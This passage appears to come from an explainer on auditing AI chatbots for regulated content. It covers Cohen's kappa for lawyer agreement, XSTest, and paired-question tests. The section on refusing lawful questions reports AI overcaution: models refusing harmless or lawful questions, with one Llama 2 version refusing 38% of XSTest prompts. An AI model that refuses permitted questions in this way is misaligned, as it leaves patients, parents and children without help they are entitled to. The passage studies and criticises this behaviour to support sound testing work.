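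Even without a commercial interest, two lawyers may disagree about whether an answer breaks a rule. Suppose two lawyers independently review 200 answers, each marks 10% as violations, and they agree on 90% of the answers. If they had marked answers at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

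A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these lawyers agree only moderately. A report that gives only the 90% figure would make the legal verdicts look more certain than they are. The lawyers should write down the rule, the state or country, and the assumed user for each answer before they compare verdicts, because some disagreements come from different assumptions about the facts.

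An auditor may never see any of this if the company claims legal privilege over the results.

### When a model refuses a lawful question

The easiest way to pass a test for regulated content is to refuse everything. DLA Piper warns that companies react to legal findings by adding controls so strict that a system gives little more than stock answers. A chatbot that won't tell a patient the dose printed on a medicine's label avoids one legal risk, but it leaves a lawful question unanswered, a failure researchers call over-refusal.

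Röttger and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest*, a set of 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. One version of Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. That model is out of date, but the design of *XSTest* is still useful because it tests whether a model responds to a question's meaning or to an alarming word.

For regulated content, a tester can write pairs of questions that differ only in a legally relevant fact. For example, the tester might ask a broker's chatbot how a bond works, and then whether a particular customer should buy it. The model passes a pair only if it handles both questions correctly. A model that refuses everything or answers everything would get half of the questions right but pass none of the pairs.

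Testers should also distinguish between kinds of refusal. If someone in Illinois describes a mental health crisis, a chatbot can decline to act as a therapist and still give the number of a crisis line. A flat refusal may also comply with the law but leave the person without help. Similarly, a filter that blocks every mention of child abuse would block a child asking how to report an abuser, a parent who has noticed warning signs and a teacher looking for the right authority. A tester can write those questions and publish the results without special authorisation.
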